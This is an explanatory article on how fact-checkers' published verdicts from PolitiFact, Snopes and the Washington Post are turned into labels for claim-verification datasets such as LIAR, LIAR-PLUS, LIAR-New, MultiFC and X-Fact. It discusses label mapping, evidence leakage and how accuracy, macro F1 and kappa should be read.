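# Fact-checker verdicts as training and evaluation labels for claim verification

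## How a published fact-check becomes a label

Fact-checking organisations investigate public claims and publish a rating of how true each one is. Well-known US examples include PolitiFact, Snopes and the Washington Post's Fact Checker column. Computer scientists collect these ratings and use them as correct answers when they train and test software for *claim verification*, the task of judging whether a claim is true, usually from evidence.

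A *verdict* is the rating that a fact-checking organisation publishes, such as "Half True". A *label* is what a dataset stores as the correct answer, which may be the verdict itself or a category that the dataset's builders derived from it. Journalists write verdicts for readers, and a good deal of editorial judgment goes into them. Readers can follow that judgment in the article, but a one-word label leaves it out.

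### Choosing the claim

PolitiFact began in 2007 as an election-year project of the Florida newspaper now called the Tampa Bay Times, and the nonprofit Poynter Institute has owned it directly since 2018. Its journalists look for statements to check in speeches, transcripts, press releases, campaign brochures, television and social media. About a third of the claims they checked came from readers' suggestions, according to PolitiFact text quoted in Wagner's (2018) assessment of the organisation for the International Fact-Checking Network.

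PolitiFact can't check every statement, so its *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter* lists five questions for choosing which ones to check. Is the statement rooted in a verifiable fact? (Opinions are excluded, and some hyperbole is allowed in political rhetoric.) Does it seem misleading or sound wrong? Is it significant, rather than an obvious slip of the tongue? Are other people likely to repeat it? Would a typical person hear it and wonder whether it is true?

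Two of those questions favor doubtful statements, so an accurate statement that also sounds accurate has little chance of being selected. The ratings fit this pattern. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested models on a sample of 6,137 PolitiFact claims spread over 18 years. Only 639, about 10%, were rated True, while 3,681, or 60%, received one of the three ratings at the false end of the scale. PolitiFact also tries to pick statements from both parties, "without keeping count", and more often checks the party in power and people who repeatedly make misleading or attention-getting statements. The share of False ratings on a politician's record is therefore not an estimate of how often that politician says false things.

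Other organisations choose claims differently. Snopes, which grew out of debunking folklore and urban legends, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that its policy is to check whatever the most readers are asking about or searching for, whether or not the staff think it is important. The Post's column normally checks political figures' statements on issues of great importance, but during Donald Trump's first presidency it set out to catalogue all of his false or misleading statements. The resulting database, used in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023), contained 30,573 statements. PolitiFact, using its usual selection process, rated 938 Trump statements over the same term.

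### Settling the verdict

Once PolitiFact has picked a claim, a reporter tries to contact the speaker, looks up what other fact-checkers have found, searches the web and databases, consults experts and reads primary documents where possible. The published article lists its sources. Because reporters look at earlier fact-checks, two organisations' verdicts on the same claim may not be independent measurements.

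At PolitiFact, the reporter proposes a rating and agrees on it with an assigning editor, who then takes the draft to two more editors. All four discuss whether the statement is literally true, whether it is open to another reading, whether the speaker proved it, and how PolitiFact has handled similar statements before (it calls this its "jurisprudence"). The three editors then vote, and two votes decide the rating, which is the same whether the vote is unanimous or 2–1.

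PolitiFact puts the burden of proof on the speaker and rates a statement on the information available when the speaker made it. Under either rule, the verdict may not match whether the claim is true. For example, Harry Reid, then the Democratic leader in the US Senate, said that someone had told him Mitt Romney had paid no taxes for ten years. PolitiFact rated this Pants on Fire, its harshest verdict. A Nieman Lab reporter, whom PolitiFact had allowed to watch its rating process, pointed out that nobody could know whether Romney had paid no taxes until someone produced evidence. The burden-of-proof rule makes the rating defensible, but a dataset that treats the rating as a judgment of truth labels an unproven claim as false.

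PolitiFact's scale, the Truth-O-Meter, has six ratings. The table splits PolitiFact's definition of each into its parts. WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings* (2019) gives the same six definitions, and DeVerna and colleagues copied them into their prompts in 2025, so the wording has been stable for some years.

| Rating | Accuracy | What is missing | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | accurate | nothing significant | |
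| Mostly True | accurate | clarification or additional information | |
| Half True | partially accurate | important details, or the proper context | |
| Mostly False | contains an element of truth | critical facts that would change the impression | |
| False | not accurate | | |
| Pants on Fire | not accurate | | makes a ridiculous claim |

PolitiFact's True and Mostly True ratings both mean that a claim is accurate, but a Mostly True claim needs additional information. Claims rated False or Pants on Fire are both inaccurate, and the only difference is that PolitiFact also considers the latter ridiculous. As Markowitz and colleagues point out, calling a claim ridiculous describes how the speaker made it and doesn't change how false it is.

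The middle ratings are harder to tell apart because accuracy and context both change from one to the next. Suppose a mayor correctly says that burglaries fell by 10% last year but leaves out that they had doubled the year before. "Accurate but needs additional information" points to Mostly True, while ignoring critical facts that would give a different impression points to Mostly False, so the editors have to decide. The six ratings are ordered, but they combine factual error, omission and absurdity rather than measuring one quantity, and a model that learns to predict them has to learn how PolitiFact's editors weigh the three.

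### Scales that do not line up

Snopes has many more categories. Propaganda Critic's *Debunking Rumors With Snopes* reproduces most of the definitions as they stood in 2018. Five of the ratings form a familiar ladder from True through Mixture to False. Several of the others do not sit on the ladder at all:

- Miscaptioned covers a real photograph or video that circulates with a false account of its origin, context or meaning.
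- Correct Attribution means that the person did say or write the quoted words. Whether the words are true is a separate matter.
- Outdated is for items whose original rating later events have made irrelevant, for instance a protest against a law that legislators have since repealed.
- Unproven is for claims that the evidence neither establishes nor definitively refutes. Reid's remark about Romney would fit it well.

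Snopes also has ratings for satire and legends. *Labeled Satire* applies to claims derived from content that its creator or audience describes as satire, and *Originated as Satire* includes satirical content that someone stripped of its markings and reposted elsewhere. *Legend* applies to a tale that circulates widely in varying versions, with the teller vouching for it. Snopes says a tale can be an urban legend whether or not the events happened.

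Converting fact-checkers' ratings to true or false labels requires a *label mapping*, a rule that turns one rating scale into another. When a photograph is rated "Miscaptioned", the picture is real but the caption is false, so the right binary label depends on which of the two the stored claim is about. Snopes warns in *Fact Check Ratings* that a rating evaluates the specific wording of the claim printed on the page. A dataset that stores the headline or the original social media post instead attaches the rating to a different sentence.

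Even ratings with the same name need care, because fact-checkers can define them differently. Snopes rates a claim Mostly False when its primary elements are demonstrably false, though some side details may be accurate. PolitiFact uses the same rating for a claim that contains an element of truth but leaves out critical facts. A claim whose main point is right but whose framing misleads could get this rating from PolitiFact but would not meet Snopes' definition.

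The Washington Post's scale runs the other way, from mild to severe. *World of trade-offs*, from the Reynolds Journalism Institute, recounts that Michael Dobbs, who proposed the column in 2007, wanted a Pinocchio nose that grew with the falsehood, but an editor changed it to a scale of one to four. Ballotpedia's *The Washington Post Fact Checker* reprints the definitions. One Pinocchio means shading and omissions without outright falsehoods, which the Post says one could view as "mostly true". Two mean significant omissions or exaggerations, possibly with no factual error. Three mean significant factual error or obvious contradictions, and four mean "whoppers". Glenn Kessler, who ran the column after Dobbs, told the Columbia Journalism Review that his team could spend hours debating whether a claim deserved three or four.

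A Post rating depends partly on factors outside the claim. According to the column's guide, *About the Fact Checker*, it judges prepared texts more harshly than live interviews and makes some allowance for politicians who admit an error. In 2018 the Post added a Bottomless Pinocchio for politicians who repeat a false claim so often that they are in effect running a disinformation campaign, as The Week's *Trump has made so many false claims* reported. Because that rating depends on repetition, a system given only the text of a claim can predict it only by guessing who is speaking.

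### From archive to dataset

Turning a published fact-check into a label is mostly web scraping. DeVerna and colleagues scraped 25,224 items from PolitiFact's archive, covering 2007 to October 2024. For each item they stored the statement, the verdict, the speaker or source, the dates of the statement and the fact-check, topic tags and the link, and they retrieved the article text separately. They then removed 298 items from the Flip-O-Meter, a separate PolitiFact scale for whether an official has changed position. Keeping these would have mixed verdicts such as "Full Flop" with the truth ratings. They also removed 55 Spanish-language articles that they could not parse reliably and 260 items that caused problems when they summarised the articles, which left 24,611.

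The other contents of the row matter as much, because they can reveal the label. In one dataset on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models, a row about train times between Cleveland and Cincinnati has the label "true" and includes the text of the fact-check, which ends with "We rate his statement as True". A model that receives this text as evidence can copy the answer from the last line. This is *evidence leakage*, in which a model receives or finds material that contains the verdict or was written after it.

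Researchers use the finished labels to train models and to evaluate them. In training, the model assigns a probability to each possible rating, and its parameters are adjusted to make the stored label more probable. Researchers have used LIAR, a dataset of 12,836 statements with PolitiFact's ratings, for this purpose since 2017. In evaluation, the model rates each claim, and researchers count how often its rating matches the label. If PolitiFact's editors are too harsh on some kind of claim, a model trained on their verdicts will tend to be too harsh on it as well, and a test that uses labels from the same archive will count those ratings as correct.

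DeVerna and colleagues say they measure how well AI systems reproduce the labels of professional fact-checkers. They gave the models PolitiFact's six label definitions and a seventh option, "Not enough information". Their basic prompt included the speaker and the claim, but not the date of the statement or the burden-of-proof rule. On a claim like Reid's, a model that followed the prompt exactly would choose "Not enough information" and be scored against the label Pants on Fire.

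### Accuracy, macro F1 and kappa

Suppose a system rates 50 claims, and a fact-checker's verdicts serve as the labels. This example uses three ratings instead of six to keep the arithmetic short, and its numbers are invented.

| | System: True | System: Half True | System: False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label: True | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Label: Half True | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Label: False | 0 | 4 | 26 | 30 |
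| Total | 5 | 10 | 35 | 50 |

*Accuracy* is the share of claims on which the two match: (4 + 4 + 26) / 50 = 0.68.

*Macro F1* is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the system's uses of a label that were right, and recall is the share of the claims with that label that the system found. For True, precision is 4/5 = 0.80 and recall is 4/10 = 0.40, so F1 is 0.53. F1 is 0.40 for Half True and 0.80 for False, which makes macro F1 0.58. Because each label has equal weight, the 10 True claims count for as much as the 30 False ones.

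*Cohen's kappa* asks how much better the match is than chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is 0.68, as above. Chance agreement is how often the system and the fact-checker would agree if each kept its own totals but assigned the ratings at random. That is 0.20 × 0.10 for True, 0.20 × 0.20 for Half True and 0.60 × 0.70 for False, which adds up to 0.48. Kappa is therefore (0.68 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa is the same if the two raters swap places, so it is suitable for comparing two fact-checkers when neither one's ratings can be treated as the correct answers.

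The differences matter because verdicts are unevenly distributed in fact-check archives. A program that answers "False" to everything scores 0.60 accuracy on the invented table, with a macro F1 of 0.25 and a kappa of exactly 0. On DeVerna and colleagues' 6,137 real claims, 1,931 of which PolitiFact rated False, the same program would score 0.31 accuracy and a macro F1 of about 0.08.

In these plain forms, all three measures count a near miss as a full error, so calling a True claim Half True is as wrong as calling it False. All three also depend on the label mapping. If a researcher folds Half True into True, the accuracy of the system in the table rises from 0.68 to 0.74, even though its answers haven't changed. Folding Half True into False raises it to 0.86 instead. Kappa changes less, from 0.38 to 0.43 with the first mapping and 0.46 with the second.

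## LIAR: 12,836 statements rated by PolitiFact

In early 2017, the public datasets available for training claim-verification models on journalists' verdicts were small. One held 221 statements and another held 300 rumors. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced LIAR, a dataset of 12,836 statements rated by PolitiFact. Wang downloaded them through PolitiFact's API, which let programs read its archive. Researchers were still testing models on LIAR in 2026.

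The statements date mainly from 2007 to 2016 and average 17.9 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). Most come from politicians' news releases, interviews, speeches, advertisements, tweets and debates, and some from Facebook posts and chain emails. Wang assigned 10,269 to training, 1,284 to validation (tuning a model's settings) and 1,283 to testing. Each row stores the statement, its label, subject and context, and the speaker's name, job, home state and party, but not the date. Five further columns, which Wang calls the "credit history", count verdicts that PolitiFact has given the speaker.

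Republicans made 5,687 of the statements and Democrats made 4,150. Another 2,185, such as those from Facebook posts, have no party. PolitiFact's ratings differ between the parties, so a model can use the party column to help predict the label.

LIAR keeps all six PolitiFact ratings but uses the old name for Mostly False, which was Barely True. It has 1,050 statements rated Pants on Fire and between 2,063 and 2,638 for each of the other ratings. About 44% of its statements have one of the three ratings at the false end of the scale, compared with 60% in the sample that DeVerna and colleagues drew from PolitiFact's whole archive.

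### Wang's baselines

Wang's models received no evidence, so they had to predict PolitiFact's rating from the wording of a statement, with or without the metadata.

| Input and model | Test accuracy on six labels |
|---|---|
| Most common label every time | 20.8% |
| Text, logistic regression | 24.7% |
| Text, support vector machine | 25.5% |
| Text, convolutional neural network | 27.0% |
| Text and party, neural network | 24.8% |
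| Text and credit history, neural network | 24.1% |
| Text and all metadata, neural network | 27.4% |

The text-only neural network beat always guessing the most common label by 6.2 percentage points, or about 80 test statements. That is too many to be due to chance, so the wording carries some information about the verdict. Exaggerated phrasing may tend to go with false claims, or PolitiFact may rate some topics more harshly than others. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

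Wang also concludes that metadata brings a significant improvement, but his numbers don't support that. The gain from 27.0% to 27.4% is about five of the 1,283 test statements, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The paper's significance test compares the neural network with the support vector machine, not the network with and without metadata. Adding any single metadata field lowered the network's test accuracy.

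### Changes of position stored as truth ratings

Unlike DeVerna and colleagues, Wang kept PolitiFact's Flip-O-Meter items, which rate changes of position. He took their labels for duplicates of the truth ratings and merged them, so Full Flop became false, Half Flip became half-true and No Flip became true. Under this mapping, a politician can get the label true for repeating the same falsehood for ten years, or false for openly changing their mind, even if they never said anything untrue.

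LIAR doesn't mark the merged rows, but many are recognizable because the stored "statement" is only a topic. In Hugging Face's copy, one row lists "On legalizing illegal immigrants" as a half-true statement by the broadcaster Lou Dobbs. The credit history is supposed to include the current verdict, but Dobbs's count of Half True ratings is 0, so the label almost certainly came from a Half Flip.

LIAR may contain a couple of hundred such rows. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023) lists 69 of LIAR's test statements that OpenAI's GPT-4 declined to rate. About two dozen of these, or 2% of the test set, are bare topics such as "On toll roads" and "On debating". At that rate, all of LIAR would contain about 240, which is plausible given that DeVerna and colleagues found 298 Flip-O-Meter items in the archive up to 2024. Though small, this 2% share is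 five times the gain that Wang reported from metadata.

### The kappa of 0.82

Wang reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 from a second-stage check in which he and his helpers read a random sample of PolitiFact's reports and recorded whether they agreed with the reporters' analysis. Each report lays out the evidence, argues for a rating and then announces it, so the agreement shows that the reports are persuasive but doesn't measure how reliable the labels are. To test the verdicts themselves, a second fact-checker would have to investigate the same claims without seeing PolitiFact's answer.

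A kappa of 0.82 also allows for some disagreement. If the readers used all six ratings in roughly LIAR's proportions, chance agreement would be about 0.18, and they would have disagreed with PolitiFact's verdict on about 15% of the reports, even after reading its explanation.

### The credit history

The five credit-history columns count how often PolitiFact rated the speaker Pants on Fire, False, Barely True, Half True and Mostly True, but there is no count for True. In Wang's example, Mitt Romney's counts, in that order, are 19, 32, 34, 58 and 33, or 176 verdicts in total. Wang warns that the counts include the statement whose label the model has to predict, and tells users to subtract it.

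How much the unsubtracted counts reveal about a statement's label depends on how many verdicts the speaker has. For Romney they reveal very little about any one statement, because all his rows carry the same vector. For speakers with a handful of verdicts, each zero rules out a label. In Hugging Face's rows, the Federal Transit Administration has a count of one for Pants on Fire and four zeros, and its statement is labelled Pants on Fire. An all-zero vector points to True, the only rating without a count, and an anti-abortion group in Oregon has that vector and that label.

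Wang's correction repairs the rows of people with a single verdict, but it creates a worse leak for people like Romney. This is what his vector becomes after the subtraction:

| Label of the Romney statement | Vector after subtracting it |
|---|---|
| Pants on Fire | {**18**, 32, 34, 58, 33} |
| False | {19, **31**, 34, 58, 33} |
| Barely True | {19, 32, **33**, 58, 33} |
| Half True | {19, 32, 34, **57**, 33} |
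| Mostly True | {19, 32, 34, 58, **32**} |
| True | {19, 32, 34, 58, 33} |

Every label now has its own vector, so a model trained on Romney's training rows can learn which vector goes with which label and rate his test statements without using their text.

The counts also include verdicts issued after the statement in the row. In one LIAR row, which Hugging Face displays in full, Barack Obama says that Hillary Clinton agreed with John McCain on Iran. *Clinton voted for McCain-supported Iran resolution* (Holan, 2008), the PolitiFact article behind the row, dates the statement to 30 January 2008. PolitiFact was then in its first year or so, but the row gives Obama 473 verdicts and the job title "President", a year before he took office. The row for his State of the Union remark about the fastest job growth since 1999 has the same five counts. Donald Trump is listed as "President-Elect" even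 for a debate held before the election. Wang's speaker data is evidently a snapshot from between November 2016 and January 2017, copied onto every earlier row.

A model that uses these counts to rate Obama's 2008 statement therefore has access to years of fact-checks published after he made it. Counting only the verdicts that PolitiFact published before each statement would fix both problems. LIAR has no dates, so its users would have to rebuild those counts from the archive.

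Even correct counts would partly reflect which statements PolitiFact chooses to check. Pelrine and colleagues leave the metadata out for this reason and because new social media accounts have no record.

Results that use the credit history need checking for this leak. In *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026), a baseline that used the counts reached an AUC of 1.000 on LIAR. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random claim from one class above a random claim from the other, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The paper calls the result an artefact of the counts. The counts as distributed can't alone explain a perfect score, because Obama's true and false statements share one vector, but counts adjusted row by row, as in the table above, could.

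### LIAR-PLUS: adding the fact-checker's reasoning

In 2018, Alhindi, Petridis and Muresan published LIAR-PLUS, which adds a justification to each of LIAR's 12,836 statements. The justification comes from the summary at the end of PolitiFact's article. A program extracts the summary and deletes any sentence with words identical or similar to the label, according to *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021). *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (2020) reports that the resulting justifications average 89 words, compared with 904 for the article's full explanation.

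PolitiFact's justification still reveals the conclusion after the rating is deleted. When Trump said that US gross domestic product was "never below zero", PolitiFact wrote that growth had been below zero 42 times in 68 years, which is "a lot more than 'never.'" The next sentence gives the rating, but without it a reader still knows that the claim is false and has to guess only how harshly PolitiFact rated it.

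*Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) tested a classifier that sorts evidence into credible material, unreliable material and text from fact-checks. It correctly identified 98.5% of LIAR-PLUS justifications as text from fact-checks. A system that reads these justifications is doing reading comprehension on a journalist's summary, so high accuracy doesn't show that it could check a claim no journalist had already checked. LIAR-PLUS is a reasonable dataset for teaching a model to write explanations, which is how *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* used it.

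### LIAR-New: statements that cannot be judged from their text

PolitiFact's journalists know who made a statement, when, and about what, but a model that receives only the text may not. GPT-4 declined to rate 69 test statements, including "The president campaigned against this type of legislation" and "Four out of 10 homicides are committed by gun in this city". A member of Pelrine's team reviewed all 69 and found that none could be judged as they stood. LIAR's speaker and context columns would help with some, but for others the model would also need the date. It would need the date, too, for another LIAR statement, that gas prices had risen $2 since Obama took office.

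To measure the problem, Pelrine and colleagues built LIAR-New from 1,957 statements that PolitiFact checked between late September 2021 and mid-November 2022. They chose the period because it falls after the main cutoff of GPT-4's training data. (Newer models may have trained on those fact-checks, so the protection has since weakened.) They also translated every statement into French and sorted them into three classes:

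- **Possible** (927 statements): the claim is clear, or the missing context doesn't make it difficult to evaluate.
- **Hard** (581): important context is missing, but a reader might still work it out.
- **Impossible** (449): nobody could recover the missing context, or there is no claim to check. Their example is "The senator said the earth is flat", with no senator named.

More than half of the statements, 1,030, are Hard or Impossible, but people disagree about where the lines between classes fall. In a first round with only two classes, two annotators disagreed on 72 of 200 statements, a kappa of 0.31. For the final version, three people labelled every statement. In 342 cases one of them chose Possible while another chose Impossible, and they settled these by reviewing and discussing them. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, though many labels would have to be wrong for the problem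 to be small.

PolitiFact's verdict on an Impossible statement may be correct about what the speaker said. It becomes a label error when a dataset pairs it with text that doesn't identify the claim, because the right label for the text alone is "can't tell".

Pelrine and colleagues compared GPT-4, which had no LIAR training, with RoBERTa, an older language model that they had trained on LIAR's six labels. Both had to answer true or false from the statement alone.

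| Class | GPT-4: accuracy (macro F1) | RoBERTa: accuracy (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 91.0% (73.7) | 79.4% (57.3) |
| Hard | 74.0% (68.8) | 63.9% (60.9) |
| Impossible | 71.0% (58.5) | 83.6% (71.5) |
| All | 81.2% (68.8) | 75.8% (64.0) |

GPT-4 did worse on statements with less context, as one would expect of a system that judges the claim. RoBERTa did best on the statements that nobody can judge. It can't have done so just by answering "false" every time, since a constant answer never scores above 50 on macro F1. It must have learned from LIAR which kinds of wording tend to receive which verdicts. Training on verdicts attached to incomplete text rewards learning those associations.

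Accuracy is also a poor guide here because of the label balance. These are the shares of each label, from Pelrine and colleagues' counts:

| Label | LIAR | LIAR-New |
|---|---|---|
| Pants on Fire | 8% | 18% |
| False | 20% | 55% |
| Mostly False (Barely True) | 16% | 12% |
| Half True | 21% | 8% |
| Mostly True | 19% | 5% |
| True | 16% | 2% |

If the top three rows are mapped to false, a program that always answers "false" would be right on about 85% of LIAR-New, more than GPT-4's 81.2%. But its macro F1 would be about 46, well below GPT-4's 68.8.

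Letting GPT-4 abstain makes it more accurate on the statements it does rate. When Pelrine and colleagues told it that it could answer 0.5 if it was unsure or lacked context, it did so for 906 LIAR-New statements, including 306 of the 449 Impossible ones, and its accuracy on the rest was 92.3%. On LIAR it abstained on 914 of the 1,267 test statements in their copy and got 82.2% of the remaining 353 right, so its much higher score comes from far fewer statements. *Uncertainty Resolution in Misinformation Detection* (2024) sorts the 1,030 Hard and Impossible statements in LIAR-New by the type of context missing, so that a model can ask the user for it.

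### Recent scores and what each system received

Progress has been modest on classifying statements into six labels from text alone. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) found only three comparable earlier results, the best of which was 34.5%. Pelrine and colleagues, using different criteria for comparability, put the best result at 29.4%. LIAR2, a six-label successor from 2024 with statements from 2007 to 2023, is no easier. In *DCR* (2025), a study of test data leaking into training data, the language model Qwen2.5-7B scored 24.4% on LIAR2 without being trained for the task. Random guessing would score about 17%.

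Most recent work instead reduces LIAR to two labels, counting Half True and above as true. *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (2019) counts 56% true statements under this mapping, so always answering "true" would score 56%. GPT-4 scored 66.5% when prompted to answer true or false, and a later version scored 56.0% with the same prompt. Pelrine and colleagues got their best result, 68.2%, by asking for a score from 0 to 100 and choosing the cutoff between true and false on the validation labels. The best cutoff was 71, so GPT-4 was more lenient than PolitiFact. They also found that training on all six ratings helps even when the task has two answers. RoBERTa reached 64.7% after training on six labels and 63.5% with two.

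The higher numbers come from systems with more input. *Verify as You Go* (2026) presents a browser extension that retrieves information about a claim before a language model judges it.

| Work | What the system received | Labels | Result on LIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | statement | six | accuracy 27.0% |
| Best result in *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* | statement | six | accuracy 34.5% |
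| Pelrine and colleagues | statement, cutoff tuned on labels | two | accuracy 68.2%, F1 68.1 |
| *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* | statement and speaker's identity | two | AUC 0.811 |
| The same work, full system | also a prior from the speaker's history | two | AUC 0.930, F1 0.885 |
| *Verify as You Go* | statement and retrieved material | two | F1 0.87 for true, 0.83 for false |

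The two highest F1 results both depend on information that may contain the answer. According to its paper, the Bayesian system uses speaker history only as a compressed prior and not as a direct feature, but the compressed counts still include the current and later verdicts. The retrieval result has a similar problem because LIAR's statements are at least nine years old and PolitiFact's articles about them are on the web. A search for a claim can return its verdict unless the retriever blocks those articles and the pages that repeat them.

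Pelrine and colleagues tested how much PolitiFact's articles help by giving GPT-4 the article for each LIAR-New statement. Macro F1 was 98.6 with the full article and 90.7 with the final verdict removed. An earlier version of GPT-4 scored 78.7 with the verdict removed and 68.8 with no article. Genuine evidence also helps. *Entailed Opinion Matters* (2025) used LIAR-RAW, which supplies pieces of evidence for LIAR's claims, and had a language model write arguments for and against each claim. A classifier trained on the claim alone, without those arguments, lost more than half its macro F1.

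Some uses of LIAR depend much less on its labels. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026) gives language models a speaker and a statement, varies the speaker's gender, and measures how often their answers flip between true and false. A flip is evidence of bias regardless of how PolitiFact rated the statement.

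## MultiFC: training on verdicts pooled from 26 websites

All of LIAR's labels come from PolitiFact. Pooling verdicts from several fact-checkers should reduce the influence of any one newsroom's habits, and it yields more claims, but each site has its own rating scale. *MultiFC* (Augenstein, Lioma and colleagues, 2019) pooled 34,918 claims from 26 English-language sites and kept each site's own ratings.

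MultiFC began with 43,837 claims scraped from active fact-checking sites listed by Wikipedia and the Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre at Duke University. The researchers then dropped sites without usable ratings, deleted text that gave away the verdict and discarded any rating that occurred fewer than five times. In one remaining claim, Donald Trump says that Mexico and Canada assemble cars from foreign parts and send them to the US untaxed. Its label is FactCheck.org's rating, "distorts".

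Most of the claims come from four sites. PolitiFact's statements account for 15,390 and Snopes for 6,455. Together with Truth or Fiction and the celebrity-news checker Gossip Cop, they make up 81% of the data, while eight other sites contribute fewer than 100 claims each. The count of 26 includes PolitiFact twice, once for its statements and once for its tracker of political promises, whose labels include Promise Kept, Stalled and Not Yet Rated.

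### Learning how 165 ratings relate

Together the sites use 165 ratings. HuffPost Canada's ratings are "a little baloney", "some baloney" and "a lot of baloney". Truth or Fiction has 27, including "virus!" and "grass roots movement!". Augenstein and colleagues decided against mapping the ratings to each other by hand because there were so many and the sites' guidelines don't always make clear how they correspond. They merged only obvious variants within a site, such as "distorts" and "distorts the facts". MultiFC also keeps the rating "Full Flop", which LIAR converted to false.

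Their model learns the relations between ratings as it learns to predict them:

1. A program submits the claim to Google word for word and keeps the text snippets of the top ten results.
2. A neural network that reads text in both directions (a bidirectional LSTM) turns the claim into a vector *a* and each snippet into a vector *e*.
3. For each snippet, the model joins *a*, *e*, their difference and their product into one longer vector *s*.
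4. A further layer turns *s* into a single number, the weight of that snippet. Nobody marked which snippets were useful, so the model has to infer the weights from the verdicts alone.
5. Each of the 165 ratings has a vector *l* of its own. The dot product of *l* and *s* measures how well the rating fits the claim and that snippet. The model multiplies this by the snippet's weight and adds up the results for all ten snippets.
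6. The model ignores ratings that the claim's site doesn't use and converts the remaining scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total.

The Australian broadcaster ABC rates claims "in the green", "in between" or "in the red". If a claim scored 0, 1 and 2 for these ratings, their probabilities would be 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Training adjusts the text encoders, the snippet weights and the rating vectors together. All 165 rating vectors share one space, so ratings given to similar claims with similar evidence should be close together. Truth or Fiction's many "fiction!" claims can then help the model predict "false" at a site with only forty claims.

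| Input | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 0.469 | 0.253 |
| Claim and weighted snippets | 0.613 | 0.441 |
| Claim, weighted snippets and metadata | 0.625 | 0.492 |

Micro F1 equals accuracy when every claim has exactly one label. The metadata covers the speaker, category, topic tags and the people and places the claim mentions. Sharing across sites also raised macro F1, from 0.388 when the model learned each site separately to 0.448 when the sites shared a text encoder and 0.492 when they also shared the space of rating vectors.

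The headline 0.492 is an average over sites, though, so Radio New Zealand's 21 claims count as much as PolitiFact's 15,390. The model scored a perfect 1.0 on five small sites, which Augenstein and colleagues attribute to claims whose wording often reveals the verdict. A tenth of the data was set aside for testing, so Radio New Zealand's perfect score is based on about two claims. Without those five sites, the average is 0.37. Weighting each site by its number of claims gives an average of about 0.26. The model scored 0.276 on PolitiFact's statements and 0.097 on Snopes.

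### One claim, two mapping rules

Most other datasets do convert fact-checkers' different rating scales to a single scale. The Brazilian politician Henrique Meirelles said in 2018 that social security took up 57% of the budget, and a Brazilian fact-checker rated this "Exagerado", or exaggerated. *X-FACT* (Gupta and Srikumar, 2021), a multilingual dataset, maps that rating to Partly True, the middle of a five-step truth scale. Anyone who then wants only two classes has to decide where to put the Partly True claims.

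Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, count PolitiFact's Half True as mostly true. *Fact Checking Beyond Training Set* (2024), which uses part of MultiFC, assigns "Support" to claims rated True and "Refute" to all others. The first rule labels Meirelles's claim true and the second labels it false, so a model would get opposite training signals from the same claim, evidence and verdict.

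Switching from one rule to the other flips 39% of the labels in the PolitiFact data that Sahitaj and colleagues collected. Of the 17,856 claims, 3,534 are Half True and 3,347 are Mostly True, and all of these change label. The stricter rule is especially hard to defend for Mostly True, since PolitiFact defines such claims as accurate.

*A Richly Annotated Corpus for Different Tasks in Automated Fact-Checking* (Hanselowski, Stab and colleagues, 2019) maps two Snopes ratings, Mixture and Unproven, to "not enough information". This label suits Unproven, but Snopes rates a claim Mixture when it has enough information to find significant parts true and others false. A model trained on this mapping learns to report missing evidence when the evidence supports part of a claim and refutes another.

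| Work | Half True | Mixture | Unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augenstein and colleagues | kept | kept | kept |
| Gupta and Srikumar | Partly True | no Snopes data | Unverifiable, for similar ratings |
| Hanselowski and colleagues | no PolitiFact data | not enough information | not enough information |
| Sahitaj and colleagues, two classes | mostly true | no Snopes data | no Snopes data |
| *Fact Checking Beyond Training Set* | Refute | Refute | Refute |

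Keeping the ratings separate also has a drawback, because a model that outputs "some baloney" is of little use to someone who wants to know whether a claim is true. A developer eventually has to map the outputs instead of the labels, but the original verdicts remain in the data, so another researcher can try a different rule.

### The Snopes corpus and X-Fact

Hanselowski and colleagues collected 6,422 Snopes claims with the passages that Snopes quotes in its articles. Crowd workers marked whether each passage supports the claim, refutes it or does neither, and two groups of workers agreed with a kappa of 0.7. Although false verdicts far outnumber true ones, 6,734 passages support their claim and only 2,266 refute it. Many of the supporting passages come from the hoax sites that Snopes was debunking. The correlation between a claim's verdict and its surplus of supporting passages was only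 0.16.

A model therefore can't recover Snopes's verdict by counting passages for and against. It also needs information about which sources are reliable, and the experiment didn't give it the sources. The best model used only the relevant sentences as input and reached a macro F1 of 0.485 on the three mapped classes, compared with 0.333 for random guessing. Some of the remaining error probably comes from the mapping, since we would expect contradictory evidence for many Mixture claims.

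X-Fact has 31,189 claims in 25 languages, none of them English. Gupta and Srikumar worked out its seven labels with Factly, an Indian fact-checking organisation, and mapped each site's ratings to them by hand. Five labels form a truth scale, one is for unverifiable claims, and one is for everything else. The claims come from at most 31 websites, because Gupta and Srikumar started with 85 and removed 54 where one label covered more than 80% of the claims. Removing those sites makes training easier but leaves out fact-checkers that publish almost only debunkings. Later papers, including *SEEK* (2026), give the number of websites as 85, which was the count before the removal.

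X-Fact's most useful feature is its three separate test sets, which cover claims from sites in the training data, claims from new sites in languages in the training data, and claims in new languages.

| Input | Familiar sites | New sites | New languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label every time | 6.9 | 10.6 | 7.6 |
| Claim | 38.2 | 16.2 | 14.7 |
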